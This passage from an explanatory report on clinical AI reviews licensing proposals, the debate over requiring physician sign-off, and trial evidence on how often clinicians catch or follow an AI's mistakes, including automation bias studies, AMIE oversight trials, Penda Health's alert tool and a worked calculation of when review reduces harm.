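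The bill would also make the licence hard to restrict. Any rule that materially narrowed what an AI provider may do would need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board appointed by the governor, and other licensing boards could not limit reliance on the service. The company would name a doctor as medical director, who would not be automatically liable for the AI's output. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed.

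*U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a proposal that follows medical licensing more closely. A licence would set the AI's scope of practice, and each hospital would decide which tasks within that scope the AI may perform there, much as hospitals decide which operations a surgeon may do. The developer would retest the AI every year with updated tests and report clinical results to a board. A hospital could withdraw a task or switch the AI off if the AI's results fell below a threshold.

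The local step matters because a developer's good results may not hold for another hospital's patients. It also gives two separate bodies the power to stop the AI. The disadvantage is that a small rural hospital, which may need the AI most, may have few people able to run such checks.

Suspending an AI under any of these licences could interrupt care for everyone who uses it, whereas suspending a doctor affects that doctor's patients. A board might therefore hesitate to suspend an AI, especially one that had replaced the clinicians who used to provide the service. Any licence should require a plan for patients' care when the AI stops.

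### The case against mandatory sign-off

The best argument against requiring sign-off on every decision is that clinicians' time is scarce. In the example with 1,000 requests, the AI is at least 98 percent confident in 700 of them. If a doctor needs three minutes to review each, those 700 take 35 hours, enough time for 105 appointments of 20 minutes. If the AI is calibrated and the doctor catches half of its eight mistakes, the review prevents four wrong decisions. The 105 appointments might well do more good. Some patients also run out of medicine while they wait for a signature.

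For people without a doctor, the alternative to AI may be no care at all. The Cicero Institute argues that licensing AI would ease shortages of clinicians and lower costs. It also notes that without a licence, insurers have no established way to pay for an AI's services. Companies then charge patients directly, which shuts out people who cannot afford it.

Doctors also have a financial interest in the rules they recommend, because if the law requires a doctor's signature, someone has to pay a doctor to provide it. The AMA has long opposed letting nurse practitioners and other clinicians do more without a physician, and anaesthetists who objected to Sedasys stood to lose work to it. A profession that sets the standard for its competitors may demand more of them than of its own members. For example, boards do not normally ask a doctor to prove an error rate below 0.5 percent before renewing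 a prescription.

These are serious objections to requiring sign-off for everything. But the calculation about doctors' time holds only if the AI is calibrated. With the overconfident AI, the same 35 hours of review would prevent 18 wrong decisions instead of four. Nobody knows which calculation applies until someone has measured the AI's calibration on similar patients, so it is reasonable to require sign-off while collecting that evidence.

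Both sides have financial interests. Nonalgorithmic, whose author is a physician, points out that the Cicero bill's cap on some damages and its limits on new rules would benefit AI companies. The survey also suggests that doctors are not only protecting their income. Their support fell from 23.5 percent for low-risk refills to 14 percent when the patient was medically complex. Self-interest could explain their support for low-risk refills, which are tedious and often unpaid, but concern for safety better explains the drop.

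Requiring a doctor's sign-off also need not leave patients without their drugs. An AI could authorise a week's supply of apixaban while a doctor reviews the 90-day renewal, much as Utah's pharmacists can already give emergency refills. Patients without a doctor would have no one to review the renewal, so the company running the AI would have to employ doctors to do it, as Doctronic already does.

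## How well clinicians catch a machine's mistakes

A doctor who must approve an AI's decisions protects patients only by rejecting the wrong ones. Agreement rates like those from Utah's pilot can't show how often doctors do this, because a doctor who approved everything without reading it would agree with the AI every time. Researchers get a better measure by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

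### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, including how to judge their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

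The doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025). The graders did not know which advice a doctor had received.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7) |
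| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (95% CI 10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of an error, because the second group got good advice in half of its cases. If those doctors did as well as the first group on that half, the unadjusted figures imply that they chose the correct top diagnosis in about 62 percent of the cases with errors.

Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial does not show that doctors would do better without it. An earlier trial by the same researchers found that AI training raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points, according to KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026). But in the later trial, wrong advice misled many doctors even though they had been trained to stay alert to automation bias. That is a difficulty for rules such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, under which the people overseeing an AI are expected to stay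 alert to that bias.

An older experiment, published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, found a larger effect. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the radiologists saw suggested grades they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

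| Radiologists' experience | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more often than the right one when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Not every wrong grade would have harmed a patient, because some neighbouring grades lead to the same follow-up.

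Explanations might help clinicians notice bad advice, and the US exemption for decision support relies on this. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in another 2023 experiment by asking clinicians to judge the causes of hospital patients' breathing failure. McKnight's Senior Living reports that the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time without AI. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and with explanations added it was still 9.1 points lower than without AI. The improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* also notes. The experiment is only indirect evidence about the exemption because its explanations were highlighted areas on X-rays, which may be harder to check than the reports of studies that the FDA recommends providing.

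### Drug alerts and double checks

Before AI, hospitals had long experience with software that warns doctors about the drugs they order. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of the alerts.

Clinicians were right to ignore many of these alerts. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined 157,483 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 53 percent. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of those overrides appropriate, but the share was 92 percent for allergy alerts and only 12 percent for alerts about kidney function. A doctor who has learned from the allergy alerts to click past warnings may miss one about a patient whose kidneys can't clear the drug.

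Clinicians may override good alerts for a reason similar to the one behind automation bias. They learn how reliable a machine usually is and respond to that instead of examining each case. This leads them to dismiss useful warnings when most warnings are useless, and to accept wrong recommendations from a machine that is usually right.

Double checks by two people have a related weakness because few are independent. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of them, but the nurses did an independent one for only 36. For 3,296 doses, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check. The researchers found no significant link between these checks and fewer errors.

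A second person can still help. In a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, Douglass and colleagues (2018) found that all the pairs told to double-check noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54 percent of those using a single check. For a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, the figures were 33 and 9 percent. The trial was small, but it suggests that a second person is much better at spotting a wrong label than at finding an error that requires a new calculation, as many AI errors do.

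### Doctors reviewing an AI's consultations

Google has tested a form of sign-off in which the doctor does not have to be present while the AI talks to the patient. The study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), used 60 simulated cases with actors as patients. A version of Google's AMIE system interviewed each actor by text but was not supposed to give individual medical advice. It then wrote up the case with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. An experienced doctor later read and edited all this, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. Two comparison groups, one of early-career doctors and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, did the same job as the AI.

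The AI's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7 percent of cases, compared with 63.3 percent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3 percent for the early-career doctors. Doctors spent about 40 percent less time reviewing an AI case than doctors in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation.

The reviewing doctors' edits improved the quality of the AI's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. The doctors reliably removed details that the AI had made up, and some of their edits only shortened the notes, a change the independent raters may not have valued. But the raters approved of the doctor's final decision in only half of the AI cases, mostly because they thought the doctor had not edited the notes appropriately.

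The doctors also depended on the AI's questions and, like Utah's reviewers, had no answers to those it left out. Each case had ten warning symptoms that an interviewer might ask about. The AI asked about 64 percent of them on average, more than either group of clinicians did, and a good interviewer isn't expected to ask about all ten.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) later tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched every chat live, with instructions to stop it if the patient seemed at risk. No chat had to be stopped, but supervisors clarified or corrected something three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Even so, with only 100 chats, the true rate of dangerous conversations could be as high as 3 percent. The clinic had also already excluded emergencies,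 pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 percent of cases, and its first choice was right in 56 percent. After talking to AMIE, each patient saw a clinician who had been sent the transcript, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read it. Live supervision takes up a doctor's time for the whole conversation, so it suits a safety study better than everyday care. Google has since begun a nationwide randomised study with the provider Included Health, and the study is ongoing, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

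### When the AI checks the clinician

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI to check its clinicians' work. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years plus an internship and treat patients on their own. As an officer types notes, a tool called AI Consult reads them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer can ignore a yellow signal but must open and acknowledge a red one before continuing. The officer still makes every decision. One officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home an infant who turned out to have a heart defect.

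In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

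At first, the officers often did not correct the problem that had triggered a red alert. After a month, their rate of unresolved red alerts was only slightly lower than that of colleagues who never saw the alerts. The rate fell substantially after Penda coached the officers individually, told each one how they ranked against their peers, and asked them to finish their notes before sending patients for medicine.

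In a later randomised trial, published in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more.

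The trial's review of 1,000 red alerts helps explain why the effect was small. An expert panel judged 92 percent of the alerts safe and appropriate, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The panel thought their response was justified in only 28 percent. This time the trial team used no extra incentives to encourage uptake.

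Penda's officers often rejected good advice, whereas the doctors in Pakistan often accepted bad advice. AI Consult checks decisions that clinicians make, so if it misses a mistake, the patient is usually no worse off than without the tool. But when an AI prescribes and a doctor misses its mistake, the patient takes the wrong drug.

### AI alone against AI with a clinician

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish catching an AI's errors from "synergy", in which a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. A clinician's sign-off can be useful without synergy if the clinician catches the AI's errors, but a clinician who also introduces new ones may add nothing overall.

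Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 doctors on written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76 percent, barely above the 74 percent for doctors without it, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than that second group, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

In a 2026 trial with 70 doctors, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues got better results by changing how the doctor and the AI worked together. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, then the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. Doctors averaged 75 percent without AI, 82 percent when they answered before seeing its analysis, and 85 percent when they saw its analysis first. The AI alone averaged 87 percent,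 which was not significantly different from the doctors who used it.

This is evidence that AI helps doctors with diagnosis, but not that doctors improve on AI. The main reason for caution is that both trials used written cases, with the facts already collected, so they could not measure what a clinician adds when seeing a real patient. That clinician can feel a swollen abdomen or notice that the patient looks frightened, and may know that the record is wrong. However, both trials used models that are now well behind the best, so doctors reviewing a current model's answers to the same cases would probably add even less.

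### Losing the skill to check

Catching mistakes also requires skills that clinicians may lose if they rely on AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

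A fall of six points would matter to patients, but the study was observational, with different patients in the two periods, so it cannot show that the software caused the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, although they could have searched less carefully because they had become used to the software pointing things out.

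In Penda's first study, by contrast, the share of visits in the AI group that triggered a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent, which suggests that the officers learned to avoid the mistakes the tool flagged. They had to form their own judgement before the tool commented, whereas the colonoscopy software highlights growths while the doctor is still looking. This might explain why the results differed, but nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

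### When sign-off reduces harm: an illustration

Suppose an AI makes 100,000 prescribing decisions. The numbers are invented, except that two of the catch rates, 20 and 45 percent, are close to those of the least and most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. Assume every wrong decision harms one patient unless a doctor catches it, and waiting for a signature harms one patient in 500, or 200 in total, because some run out of medicine. Each cell under sign-off is the number of patients harmed by uncaught errors plus the 200 harmed by delay.

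| Wrong AI decisions | Patients harmed without sign-off | Doctors catch 20% | Doctors catch 45% | Doctors catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 80 + 200 = 280 | 55 + 200 = 255 | 10 + 200 = 210 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 800 + 200 = 1,000 | 550 + 200 = 750 | 100 + 200 = 300 |
| 1 in 20 | 5,000 | 4,000 + 200 = 4,200 | 2,750 + 200 = 2,950 | 500 + 200 = 700 |

Sign-off reduces harm when the AI's error rate multiplied by the doctors' catch rate is greater than the rate of harm from waiting. If waiting harms 1 patient in 500 and the AI is wrong once in 20 decisions, doctors need to catch only 4 percent of its errors to make up for the delay. If the AI is wrong once in 100, they need to catch 20 percent. If it is wrong once in 1,000, sign-off does more harm than good even if doctors catch every error, because for every 100,000 patients, the delay harms 200 and the AI would have harmed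 100.

When waiting for a clinician's approval harms nobody, as with many planned operations, review reduces harm if clinicians catch any of the machine's mistakes. Reviewing every decision may still be a poor use of doctors' time.

Doctors may also overrule correct decisions, as some did in Google's simulation. If they turn one correct decision in 1,000 into a harmful one, they harm another 99 patients in the middle row, and they then have to catch about 30 percent of the errors for sign-off to be worthwhile. A real calculation would also have to weigh the severity of each harm, because a day without an antihistamine matters much less than a double dose of an anticoagulant.

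Clinicians probably catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as it improves, because people are worse at finding things they rarely see. The catch rate in the table is fixed and doesn't reflect this. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer to the normal work of a screening service, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of them, compared with 12 percent when the same images were in a set in which half showed cancer. In the trial in Pakistan, half of the altered group's cases contained errors, so doctors who see one error in 1,000 cases may well catch a smaller share than the doctors in that trial did.

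### Which designs improve checking

The most direct evidence supports warning doctors which answers look doubtful. In a second trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from a newer ChatGPT model, and the researchers again planted errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the average of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

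That is a useful gain from an inexpensive change, but its size is still quite uncertain after only one trial with written cases. The planted errors may also have been easier for other models to spot than an AI's natural mistakes. If all the models misunderstand a case in the same way, the light will be green and the doctor will have even less reason to look closely.

Asking clinicians to judge before they see the AI's answer makes the check more independent, but the medical evidence that this helps is weak. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first did no better overall, and they scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was usually right, so following it was a good strategy, and the researchers planted no errors to test whether answering first protects against bad advice. Outside medicine, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues,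 2021) studied people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Designs that made them think before accepting an AI's suggestion reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions, but participants liked these designs less.

The AI should also answer before it is given the clinician's view. In a sample of cases from Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the AI had been given them, and 3 percent of the time when it had not. A doctor could easily mistake this overlap for confirmation.

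Studies of reading speed give some support for assigning each reviewer fewer cases. In a small pilot study without AI, Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) had five radiologists read CT scans at their normal pace and at twice that pace. The rate of major misses rose from 10 percent at the normal pace to 27 percent at the faster one. US law already limits technicians who examine cervical smears by eye to 100 slides in 24 hours. No trial has yet shown how many AI decisions a doctor can review in a day before missing a larger share of the errors.

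Hospitals could also seed errors, which means mixing known mistakes into the cases that clinicians review and removing any that clinicians approve before the mistakes reach a patient. Airports test screeners in a similar way by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. Evans and colleagues' experiment shows that test cases can be added to real medical work, so seeding is a practical way to measure the catch rate, the share of mistakes that clinicians find. If doctors caught 60 of 200 seeded errors, their hospital would know that their catch rate was about 30 percent, whereas most hospitals that rely on sign-off don't know theirs. There is little evidence that seeding makes clinicians better at finding an AI's mistakes.
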